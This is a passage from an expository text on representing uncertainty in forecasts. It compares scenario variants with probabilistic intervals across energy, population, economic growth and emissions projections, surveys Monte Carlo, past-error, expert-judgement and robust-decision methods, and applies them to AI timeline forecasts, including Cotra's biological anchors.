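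They also found that the gap between the highest and lowest cases varied greatly between editions and tended to be wider when EIA published more cases. The 2016 edition had many cases, and some of its ranges were about as wide as the intervals based on past forecast errors. A reader who compared it with an earlier edition might have thought that the energy system had become more uncertain, when EIA had only run the model more times.

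Kaack and colleagues recommend publishing both side cases and an interval based on past errors. Side cases help readers see what would happen if gas became scarce or the economy slowed, which an interval can't show. The interval indicates how wrong the projection might be for any reason, including reasons nobody modelled. To provide it, EIA would only need to print the standard deviation of its past errors for each quantity and horizon.

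Forecasters in newer fields lack three decades of old projections to learn from, but they could use the fourth method, which sets the width of a range from past changes in the quantity itself. This method scored best or second best for 11 of the 18 quantities in the energy test, but it assumes the future will vary about as much as the past.

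## Population, growth and emissions projections compared with outcomes

Population forecasters have an even longer record than energy forecasters. Most statistical offices have shown uncertainty with high, medium and low variants. Demographers build these by choosing a high, medium and low path for each driver: fertility (the average number of children per woman), mortality and migration. The *cohort-component method* then projects the population for each combination of paths by moving every age group forward in time, subtracting deaths, and adding births and net migrants.

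The low and high variants of the United Nations' population projections change only fertility, with women having half a child fewer or more than in the medium variant. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014) point out in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* that these variants have no probabilistic interpretation.

### The bundling problem

Offices that vary several drivers have to decide which paths to combine. The US Census Bureau combined high fertility with low mortality and high immigration, which gives the largest population. The Social Security Administration, which pays public pensions, combined high fertility with high mortality and high immigration, which gives the fewest old people per worker. The demographer Ronald Lee criticised this practice in a 1999 article and again in *Quantifying Our Ignorance* (2004). Any such combination produces a range that suits some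 quantities and is misleading for others.

Suppose the medium projection for a country in 50 years, leaving out children, is 60 million people of working age and 20 million old people. Fertility affects only the working-age group, with a 90% range of plus or minus 12 million. Mortality affects only the old, with a 90% range of plus or minus 4 million. The two errors are independent and normally distributed.

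| | Total population (millions) | Coverage | Old people per 100 of working age | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fertility with low mortality | 64–96 | 96% | 33–33 | 0% |
| High fertility with high mortality | 72–88 | 70% | 22–50 | 98% |
| Correct 90% interval | 67–93 | 90% | 25–44 | 90% |

The first bundle gives too wide a range for total population, because the two drivers rarely reach their extremes together. It gives no range for the ratio of old to working-age people, because both groups grow or shrink by the same proportion, a fifth. The second bundle gives too narrow a range for total population and too wide a range for the ratio.

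According to the US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the Census Bureau's 1992 projections for 2050 had a range of ±26% for the working-age population and ±27% for people over 64, but only ±3% for the ratio between them. The ±3% range could be right only if errors in the two population projections were almost perfectly correlated, which the Bureau had not claimed.

Lee and the biologist Shripad Tuljapurkar built a probabilistic alternative by simulating thousands of fertility and mortality paths from US data going back to 1900. In *Stochastic population forecasts for the United States* (1994), their 95% intervals for total population were close to the Census Bureau's high and low scenarios. For the old-age ratio, however, the interval was much wider than either agency's range. They estimated almost a one in four chance that the ratio would exceed even the worst official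 case, which came from the Social Security Administration's bundle designed for this ratio.

Under the Social Security trustees' most favourable case in the late 1990s, the pension system could continue without running out of money. In simulations that also varied productivity and interest rates, Ronald Lee and colleagues found that the trust fund would run out within 75 years even at the most favourable end of the 95% interval. Official ranges could also be too pessimistic. The high cost projection for Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, was far above the top of Lee and colleagues' 95% interval.

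Goldstein defends scenarios in *Simpler Probabilistic Population Forecasts* by showing that, under certain assumptions, well-calibrated ones can approximate the intervals from a full simulation. In the example above, cutting each driver's range to 79% of its width makes the first bundle correct for total population, and cutting it to 71% instead makes the second bundle correct for the ratio. An office could publish both but would have to tell readers which scenarios to use for which quantity.

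### What past errors showed

*The Accuracy of Population Projections* (Stoto, 1983) measures error as the difference between projected and actual average growth, in percentage points a year, so that errors can be compared across countries and periods. Census Bureau projections that started from 1945 were too low by about 0.96 points on average. Underestimating growth by 0.9 points a year for 30 years makes the final projected population about 24% too small. Projections that started from 1950 were also too low, while those from 1955 to 1970 were all too high. The forecasters did not predict the baby boom, and once it started they expected it to last.

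The 21 errors provided little more information than six independent forecasts, because the starting year explained more than 95% of their variance. Stoto therefore added UN data on other developed regions and estimated that the growth error had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for the United States, compared with about 0.5 from American data alone. With the smaller figure, the two-thirds interval for the US population in 2000 was 241 to 280 million, close to the Census Bureau's low and high series, and the 95% interval was 224 to 302 million. The 2000 census counted about 281 million, just above the narrower interval.

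The official series did worse over a shorter period. In 1977, the Census Bureau projected between 220.7 and 224.1 million people for 1980. The census counted 226.5 million, above the high series but inside Stoto's 95% interval of 213.3 to 229.0 million.

The National Research Council found the same pattern in UN projections when it updated a 1998 analysis by the demographer Nico Keilman. It compared nine rounds of projections with actual populations from 1965 to 1995. The range from the low to the high variant contained the actual world population in 70% of cases. Coverage was about half for projections 5 or 10 years ahead, but almost complete at 15 years or more. For the seven world regions, coverage was under 20% at 5 years and rose to 40% at 20 years or more.

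Ranges improved at longer horizons partly because short-run fluctuations cancel out. In one of Lee's US forecasts, the 95% interval for fertility in a single distant year is 0.8 to 3.0 children per woman, while the interval for average fertility up to that year is 1.4 to 2.6. Scenarios that keep fertility high or low throughout do not reflect this difference, so a range suited to long-run population growth will be too narrow for yearly fluctuations.

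Errors also cancel across countries. Using UN forecasts since 1970, the National Research Council found a median correlation of only 0.08 between errors in different regions. The average error for a country was about eight times the error for the world. It built 95% intervals from past errors and compared their widths with the gap between the UN variants, both as percentages of the medium projection:

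| | Gap between UN variants | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 large countries, 10 years ahead (median) | 3% | 9% |
| 13 large countries, 50 years ahead (median) | 31% | 73% |
| 10 regions, 50 years ahead (median) | 32% | 45% |
| World, 50 years ahead | 32% | 22% |

The UN's high and low variants assume fertility half a child per woman above or below the medium variant. The same rule produces ranges that are too narrow for individual countries and too wide for the world. The National Research Council's 50-year intervals are less certain than they look, because the council had only four sets of UN forecasts for its model and could check none of them more than 30 years ahead.

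More complicated methods did not always reduce the errors. Stoto found that extending the growth rate of the past 5 or 10 years predicted regional populations at least as well as the UN's component method did. In the later and larger comparison, errors from assuming a constant growth rate were about a third larger than those of official projections at the country level, and about nine times as large at the world level.

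### The UN's probabilistic projections

In 2012, Adrian Raftery and colleagues proposed a method for projecting each country's population as a probability distribution. The UN first published official projections of this kind in July 2014. *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (2015) describes the procedure. A statistical model uses the history of all countries to generate many possible paths of fertility and life expectancy for each one, and the cohort-component method turns each path into a population projection. Analysts can read the intervals for total population and the old-age ratio from the same simulations, so they no longer need bundled scenarios.

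Raftery's team tested the method by using data from 1950 to 1990 to predict 1990 to 2010, and found it reasonably well calibrated. The results also suggested that the UN's old variants were too narrow for high-fertility countries and too wide for some European ones. A later review, *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes*, concludes that validation tests support the stated intervals.

Some of the new intervals have been too wide. *Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (2016) used data up to 2010 to predict populations in 2010–2015. Both the 80% and the 90% intervals contained the outcome for every country except Swaziland (97% of the countries). Coverage for life expectancy was close to the stated levels.

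According to *Bayesian Probabilistic Projection of International Migration*, the first official version allowed for uncertainty about fertility and life expectancy but still left out uncertainty about another driver, migration, which it essentially assumed would continue at current levels. This doesn't affect the world total, because every emigrant is also an immigrant somewhere else, but it could make the interval much too narrow for a small country with a lot of migration.

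Most of the evidence on coverage comes from hindcasts over 5 to 20 years, while the projections run to 2100. About a decade ago, the UN's central projection for 2100 was 11.2 billion people, with a 95% interval of 9.5 to 13.2 billion. The UN now expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* reports calculations by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that world fertility probably fell below replacement level in 2026 and that, on current trends, population will peak at about 9 billion in 2056. If they are right, the population in 2100 will be below the UN's earlier interval.

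The simulations are based on past changes in fertility, so they may underestimate the chance of an unprecedented worldwide decline. In *Forecasting Population in an Uncertain World*, Ronald Lee (2025) welcomes probabilistic methods but warns of their limitations, because births, deaths, the economy and the natural environment have changed in surprising ways in recent decades.

### Economic growth to 2100

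Climate forecasts depend on economic growth as well as population, and small differences in growth rates compound over a century. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) estimated uncertainty about growth in two ways. They surveyed experts, who gave percentiles for future growth as well as a central estimate. They also applied a statistical method to only the slow swings in past growth, because booms and recessions mostly cancel out over several decades.

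Their main result is a median growth rate of 2.1% a year in world GDP per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At 2.1%, average income in 2100 would be about 6.5 times its 2010 level. If the errors are normal, the 90% interval for growth is 0.3% to 3.9% a year, which would put average income in 2100 at between 1.3 and 32 times its 2010 level.

Both methods showed substantially more uncertainty than studies of climate damage had assumed. The wider range may still be wrong, and nobody can compare it with the outcome for decades. The experts could be overconfident, as they were about energy technology, or the past could be a poor guide to the rest of the century.

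Christensen and colleagues estimate a greater than 35% probability that greenhouse gas concentrations will exceed those in RCP8.5, then the most severe of the standard climate pathways. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If growth is as uncertain as they find, the highest pathway isn't an upper bound.

That probability also depends on other drivers. The *Kaya identity* breaks emissions from energy into four factors:

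CO₂ emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × CO₂ per unit of energy

Suppose, for illustration, that emissions in the highest pathway grow by 1.5% a year, population grows by 0.4%, and emissions per dollar of GDP fall by 1.4%. Actual emissions will grow faster than the pathway if GDP per person grows by more than 2.5% a year. If the forecast for growth in GDP per person has a median of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the chance of that is about 36%. If emissions per dollar fall by 2.4% a year instead, GDP per person has to grow by more than 3.5%, and the chance drops to 10%. A forecaster who is right about the uncertainty in growth can therefore still greatly overestimate the risk of extreme emissions by assuming that emissions per dollar will fall too slowly.

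### Emissions below the baselines

In a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5 as "business as usual". RCP8.5 was one of the highest *baseline scenarios*, which assume no new climate policy. According to *IPCC baseline scenarios over-project CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Pielke, 2020), Hausfather and Peters found that observed emissions and the International Energy Agency's projections diverged substantially from such high-emission scenarios.

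Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy disagreed later that year, calculating that RCP8.5 matched total CO₂ emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1%. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on land use emissions, which are hard to measure, and that the problem with RCP8.5 was its fossil fuel emissions. Cumulative emissions over such a short period are also a weak test, because the pathways start from nearly the same point and diverge slowly.

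Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, used the Kaya identity to find out why emissions were lower than in the baselines. They compared the scenarios with observations since 2005 and with energy agencies' outlooks to 2040. Most of the past gap arose because GDP per person grew more slowly than the scenarios assumed, even before the COVID-19 pandemic. In the agencies' outlooks, energy also produced less CO₂ than in the baselines, mainly because the agencies expected less coal use.

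Some experts thought faster growth later in the century could close the gap. Burgess and colleagues considered a catch-up of that size unlikely because of ageing populations, debt, future crises and climate damage, which the baselines left out. They also noted that past economic forecasts had tended to be too high. Their argument about the central estimate of growth is compatible with Christensen and colleagues' argument about how widely growth could vary.

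The reason for the gap affects how we should judge the scenarios. Like EIA's projections under current law, a no-policy baseline hasn't failed if new policies bring emissions below it. But where the gap comes from slower economic growth, the baselines used the wrong value for a driver they included, unless climate policy caused the slowdown. Nobody has suggested that climate policy was the main cause.

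### The scenarios of 2026

Climate modellers use a handful of scenarios meant to span a wide range of plausible outcomes (Carbon Brief, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, published in April 2026, van Vuuren and colleagues set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate models. They lowered the top of the range because they judged that the cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions had made the old high levels implausible. The bottom of the range moved up, and preliminary estimates in the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* show that even the lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century.

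People disagreed about what this meant for RCP8.5. The critical post *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* stressed that such high emissions were now considered implausible in the scenario's official successors, and the US president said that the UN had admitted its projections were wrong. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, welcomed the change as a sign of progress but warned against overstating it. RCP8.5 was at the high end of the baselines, so the world might never have followed it even without climate policy.

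On average, the baselines lead to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Hausfather and colleagues therefore estimate that policy and technology have reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C, compared with 1.7°C if RCP8.5 is the starting point. These figures imply about 2.8°C of warming in the new medium scenario and 4.5°C under RCP8.5. If a planner had treated RCP8.5 as the central forecast, adding higher scenarios would have widened the range without correcting its centre, which was 1.7°C above the new medium scenario.

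A narrower range of emissions still leaves a wide range of possible temperatures. WCRP warns that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new high scenario, because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

### Lessons for AI forecasts

The bundling problem applies to AI forecasts. In the earlier worked example, pairing fast compute growth with fast algorithmic progress made the range for effective compute too wide. The same scenarios made the range for the ratio of algorithmic to compute growth too narrow, with a 90% half-width of 0.1 powers of ten a year instead of the 0.36 that is correct for independent drivers. A government considering a limit on compute needs that ratio to estimate how much progress might continue without more chips.

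Population forecasts have two advantages over AI forecasts. First, most of the women who will be of childbearing age in the next 25 years are already alive, so forecasters mainly have to estimate how many children these women will have. The closest equivalent in AI is a data centre under construction, which gives some information about compute for the next few years but little about algorithms. Second, population changes slowly. With Stoto's standard deviation of 0.3 points, the 90% interval for a population four years ahead extends about 2% either side of the central forecast, compared with a factor of 28 either side for effective compute in the worked example.

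The UN has made world population projections since the 1950s, and demographers can treat countries as partly independent tests of their methods. METR's time horizons cover only AI systems released since 2019. Leading AI developers use similar chips and methods, so an unexpected improvement or a shortage may affect all of them at once, and forecasters can't assume that errors for different developers will cancel out as errors for different countries do.

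Because AI progresses quickly, forecasters can notice sooner when a range is badly centred. It took about 15 years of data to show clearly that the economic growth assumed in the emissions baselines was too high, but METR's measurements cast doubt on its seven-month doubling time within about 13 months of publication.

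## Wider ways of representing uncertainty

Forecasters who find a few scenarios too limiting have four main alternatives. They can simulate many drivers at once, measure how wrong earlier forecasts were, ask experts for ranges, or look for conditions that would make a plan fail.

### Monte Carlo simulation over many inputs

A Monte Carlo forecast of effective compute might have ten inputs, including investment, chip production, chip efficiency and the rate of algorithmic progress. The analyst draws new values for all ten in every run and has to decide how strongly the inputs are correlated.

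To draw two correlated inputs, the analyst first draws two independent numbers, z1 and z2, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The inputs, measured in standard deviations from their central values, are then

x1 = z1

x2 = r·z1 + √(1 − r²)·z2

where r is the correlation. Software extends the same idea to any number of inputs.

Correlations matter more as the number of inputs grows. If the effects of n inputs add up, each has a 90% half-width h, and every pair has correlation r, the half-width of the total is

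h × √(n + n(n − 1)·r)

With ten inputs and an h of 0.1 powers of ten, the half-width is 0.32 if the inputs are independent and 0.61 if every pair has a correlation of 0.3. In the correlated case, an analyst who assumed independence would publish a 90% interval that covers only about 61% of outcomes. With two inputs, the same mistake would reduce coverage only to 85%. Ten inputs have 45 pairwise correlations, and an AI forecaster has data on few of them.

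The method's great advantage over scenarios is that it needs no bundling of high values with high values. It also handles feedback and thresholds.

But any overconfidence in the input distributions carries over into the results. If the true standard deviation of every input is twice what the analyst assumed, a 90% interval covers about 59% of outcomes. More runs don't help, because they only reduce sampling noise, which is already small. With 10,000 runs, the estimated 95th percentile typically lies within 0.2 percentage points of the true one.

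Every run also uses the same equations. In the AI Futures Model, changing one curve moved the forecast for superintelligence by more than a decade, and drawing more values for the other inputs would not have revealed that.

Central banks have long used such simulations. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, runs a model of the economy many times with random shocks like those of the past and publishes the spread of results. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, point out two opposite biases in this approach. Modellers build the model with hindsight, which makes it look more accurate than any forecast made at the time, but the simulations leave out what forecasters know from other sources. In some cases, the simulated ranges come close to those based on past forecast errors.

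### Deriving a range from past changes

A forecaster can also leave out the drivers and measure how far earlier forecasts missed, as Kaack and colleagues did for US energy. If there is no record of earlier forecasts, the forecaster can calculate the expected error from past changes in the quantity itself.

Suppose the logarithm of a quantity changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and the shocks are independent with standard deviation s. The forecaster estimates the trend as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it t years ahead. The forecast error then has two independent parts:

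- The t future shocks add up, which gives a variance of t·s².
- The estimated trend has a variance of s²/m. The forecaster multiplies the trend by t, so this part has a variance of t²·s²/m.

The total error variance is therefore

s²(t + t²/m)

With six past changes and a forecast four years ahead, the forecast variance is s²(4 + 16/6) = 6.67·s², so the standard error is about 2.6·s. Future shocks contribute 60% of the variance and the error in the trend contributes 40%. The trend error contributes more than future shocks once the forecast covers more years than the data.

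The forecaster usually has to estimate s from the same few changes, and allows for this by replacing the normal distribution with the wider Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With six changes, the 90% half-width four years ahead rises from 4.2·s to 5.2·s. If s is 0.15 powers of ten, the range extends a factor of 6.0 either side of the central forecast instead of 4.3. With only three past changes and the same s, the half-width is 8.9·s, a factor of about 22.

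Measuring more often gives a better estimate of s but does little to improve the estimate of the trend, which only a longer history can do. The average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between have no effect on it. If the forecaster uses months instead of years, the variance of each shock falls to s²/12, and the formula gives (s²/12)(48 + 48²/72), which is 6.67·s², the same as with yearly data.

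### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester fibre and Japanese beer. Year by year, they estimated each technology's trend from the previous five changes and forecast its costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 hindcasts. They divided each error by the estimated s for that technology to compare steady technologies with erratic ones.

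The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies, but the average squared error was about twice what it predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to correlation between years, since an unusually fast fall in cost tends to be followed by another. They added a term that carries part of each year's shock into the next. When that part is 63%, the predicted errors match the observed ones. In the example with six past changes and four future years, this term raises the standard error from 2.6·s to 3.3·s.

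Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% to fit the errors, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. Estimating it directly from the cost data gave about 25%, which the tests rejected. The hindcasts are therefore better evidence for how errors grow over time than for how large they are. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had not clearly become cheaper over the whole period, but a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop.

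Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and follows the same relationship, s is about 0.37 powers of ten. With six years of data, a 90% range four years ahead would then extend a factor of about 38 in each direction, even if s were known exactly and shocks were independent. The range for algorithms in the earlier worked example extended a factor of 16. The factor of 38 is a rough extrapolation, because DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, became only about 2.3 times cheaper each year.

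The method can still support firm conclusions when the history is long. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels to estimate a probability of only about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### How the Federal Reserve uses past errors

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has many real forecasts to learn from. Since late 2007, it has published the typical size of past errors alongside its economic projections. Reifschneider and Tulip explain that the Fed takes the previous 20 years of forecasts from six sources, including its own staff, the Congressional Budget Office and surveys of private forecasters. For each quantity and horizon, it calculates each source's root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) and then averages these errors across the sources.

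For forecasts about three years ahead, the errors from 1996 to 2015 were about 2 percentage points for unemployment and economic growth, 1 point for inflation and 2.75 points for short-term interest rates. If the Fed forecasts 5% unemployment, the range is therefore 3% to 7%, which should contain only about 70% of outcomes. The error for unemployment was slightly larger than the standard deviation of unemployment, so the long-range forecasts had almost no predictive power.

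Reifschneider and Tulip checked how often outcomes fell within the ranges around Fed policymakers' own forecasts since late 2007. The share was 72% for growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation. These figures are close to the intended 70%, but the test is partly circular because the errors used to set the ranges include errors from the same years. Using six forecast sources also adds little independent evidence, since the correlation between their errors is typically between 0.85 and 0.98.

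The main weakness of the method is that the period it draws on may not include a shock like the next one. When the Fed introduced its error figures in 2007, the previous 20 years had included no financial crisis as large as the one about to begin. Errors for growth and unemployment then rose substantially. Economists at the Chicago Fed report that projections of next year's inflation missed by only about a quarter of a percentage point on average from 2011 to 2019, but that errors were large and persistent from 2020. The San Francisco Fed (2024) found that the projections were consistently too high from 2012 to 2020 and consistently too low from 2021, so the errors were far from independent.

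The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) for June still uses errors from the previous 20 years. That window now includes both shocks, but each shock widened the ranges only after it had happened. To compensate, Fed policymakers also say whether they think uncertainty is higher than usual. By 2017, most of them had said so in well over half of the projections, which suggests that either the normal range was too narrow or they misjudged how much uncertainty was usual.

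The Bank of England has combined past forecast errors with judgement in its fan charts, which show a forecast surrounded by widening bands of probability. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) found these charts fairly well calibrated for inflation but less so for economic growth. In *Central reservations*, the policymaker Taylor (2026) describes how the Bank published three scenarios in April 2026 instead of its usual central forecast. Scenarios can include a shock that has not happened before, but they do not show how wrong a central forecast is likely to be.

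AI forecasters have much shorter records than central banks, and the leading developers' compute has grown throughout the years that METR's time-horizon measurements cover. A range based on those years provides little evidence of how capability would respond if compute stopped growing.

### Expert judgement

Experts can consider things that no model or past record contains, such as an export ban a government is still discussing. Analysts usually ask each expert for several points on a probability distribution and then combine the answers. The experts may be overconfident, as in the forecasts of energy technology costs.

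Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, tested this by asking Harvard students to estimate unknown quantities. For each quantity, students first gave a median, then quartiles, then extreme values at both ends. About 40% of the true answers fell outside the extreme values, when only 2% should have. After the students saw how badly they had done, about 20% still fell outside. Later experiments have consistently found the same overconfidence, although critics object that many people don't understand what a 90% or 98% interval means.

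Practice with quick feedback seems to help. The review *Calibration of Probabilities* (1981) reports that experienced weather forecasters are quite well calibrated. They find out the next day whether it rained, while someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that training can also help, with less than an hour of it making forecasts of political events 6–11% more accurate. That is a good result for such short training, but the improvement is much too small to correct errors as large as those of Alpert and Raiffa's students.

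Another approach is to give more weight to experts who prove well calibrated. In the *classical model*, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer the questions of interest and also about ten calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would depart from these shares at least as much as this expert did.

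Suppose one answer falls below an expert's ranges, four fall in each part and one falls above. The expert's accuracy score is about 0.83. Another expert, with three answers below, two in each part and three above, scores about 0.002. The analyst multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and usually gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff. Because the two accuracy scores differ by a factor of more than 400, the overconfident expert can't make up the difference by giving narrower ranges.

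Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), using 33 studies from since 2006. They set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions in each study and tested them on the rest. On a score that combines accuracy and narrowness, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. Equal weighting was more accurate on the held-out questions, but performance weighting scored higher overall because its ranges were much narrower. Readers who mainly worry about overly narrow ranges might therefore prefer equal weights.

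In AI forecasting, calibration questions could cover the coming year's benchmark scores or computing investment. The analyst would still have to assume that someone who can forecast next year's benchmark scores can also forecast the 2030s.

### The gap in the AI researcher survey

The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The median dates, given earlier, were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

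An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In the RAND report, Sarma and colleagues explain the later date for occupations by saying that full automation of labour also requires companies to deploy the technology. But both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, although some may have ignored that instruction. Grace and colleagues suggest other possible reasons. For example, only the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and only the task question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

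Grace and colleagues also varied how respondents stated their probabilities. Half gave the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance by certain years. For the question about tasks, the first group's answers gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's gave a 50% chance within 34 years. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

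The combined forecast for tasks gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, a gap of 20 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the 50% date 69 years later. A survey's probability distribution can therefore leave out the largest uncertainty about its results. The results can also shift when the survey is repeated. The 50% date for tasks moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then came 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

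Expert opinion is still useful when data are scarce, and the average of many noisy guesses can be more accurate than most of them. But an analyst should ask the same question in several ways and publish how the answers differ, as Grace and colleagues did.

### Exploratory modelling and robust decision making

All of the methods above are meant to produce a probability distribution. In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Steven Bankes of RAND argued that a model can be useful even when nobody knows enough to produce one. Each run shows what would happen if one set of guesses were true. Thousands of runs can show which conclusions hold across most guesses and which depend on a few of them.

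Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes turned this idea into a method for choosing policies, *robust decision making*, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The analyst takes these steps:

1. Work with the decision makers to list the possible plans, the uncertain conditions and what would count as failure.
2. Run a plan through thousands of combinations of conditions.
3. Search the results for simple conditions that separate failures from successes.
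4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, then run it again and compare it with the alternatives.

Analysts often compare plans by *regret*, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would. A plan with low regret in most futures may not be the best choice in any of them.

Suppose an institute that tests AI systems plans to have a set of month-long tasks ready in 24 months. The best systems now have a time horizon of 10 hours. In the compute-only model, the constant c converts compute growth into time horizon growth. If compute growth and c both have their central values, the best systems reach a time horizon of one month in 28 months. The analyst runs the model with 10,000 combinations of compute growth and c, varying each evenly from half to one and a half times its central value.

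The plan fails in about 32% of runs because the systems reach a one-month time horizon before the tests are ready. Three-quarters of these failures occur when compute growth and c are both above their central values, and the plan fails in about 95% of the runs that meet this condition. In this model, the plan fails whenever the time horizon doubles in less than six months, so the institute could agree to speed up its work if measurements show doubling that fast. METR's current estimate of the doubling time is 129 days, so under such an agreement the institute would already have to speed up.

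The 32% depends on the ranges the analyst chose and on spreading the runs evenly across them, so it is not a probability of failure. The institute can instead work out how likely failure would have to be to justify changing the plan. If speeding up costs an extra £2 million and always prevents the failure, and being unprepared would cost £10 million, the institute should speed up if the probability of failure is above 20%. An expert who puts that probability at 40% and one who puts it at 80% can therefore agree on speeding up.

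Lempert and colleagues applied the method to economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. Policies that fixed a course in advance did badly in some futures. A policy that set a target for reducing pollution, but relaxed it if the cost became too high, did reasonably well in many more futures. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments choose triggers for reconsidering their AI plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

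The method still depends on a model. Analysts can vary the model's equations as well as its inputs, but, as in sensitivity analysis, they miss any drivers the model leaves out. Wide input ranges can also make every plan fail under some combination of inputs, and someone then has to judge which failures are worth spending money on. The method is of little use to a reader who only wants to know when AI systems will reach a one-month time horizon.

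### The approaches compared

Forecasters can combine these approaches, for example by using past errors to set the input distributions in a Monte Carlo simulation, or by asking experts what conditions would make a plan fail.

| Approach | What it captures | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-driver scenarios | The effect of one or two drivers | Omitted drivers and, usually, probabilities | Low: a few model runs |
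| Monte Carlo simulation | Many drivers acting together | Wrong equations, overconfident inputs and unknown correlations | Medium: a distribution for each input and a correlation for each pair |
| Past errors | Every cause of past misses, including those nobody modelled | Shocks absent from the record | Low with a long record, but unreliable with a short one |
| Expert judgement | Knowledge that is not in the data | Experts' overconfidence and the effect of wording | Medium to high: recruitment, interviews and calibration questions |
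| Robust decision making | The conditions under which a plan fails | The probability of those conditions, and drivers outside the model | High: thousands of runs and much of the decision makers' time |

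## The biological anchors forecast, checked against later data

A forecast can give one driver a full probability distribution and each of the others a single path. The best-known AI forecast of this kind is *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates when developers could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, blogger Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, gives the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

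Earlier forecasters asked when computers would match the speed of the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used that comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra instead asked how much computation it would take to train a system like the brain, which is far more than it takes to run one.

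### The compute needed and the compute available

Cotra put a brain-level system at about 10^16 operations a second. For three of the six biological comparisons, or anchors, the compute needed for training is roughly

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

If training takes 10^14 examples and each needs one second of behaviour, the total is 10^30 FLOP. If each needs a day, about 10^5 seconds, the total is 10^35 FLOP. Nobody knew which length was right, so Cotra used three ranges and added three other anchors.

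| Anchor | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on examples of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with examples of hours to days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with examples of weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
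| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems during the evolution of humans | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The combined distribution spans more than 20 powers of ten, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out.

These requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. Three growth paths then determine how quickly developers can meet them:

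- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, doubles every two years until 2040, and later levels off at 1% of GDP.
- The compute that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, up to a limit.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years.

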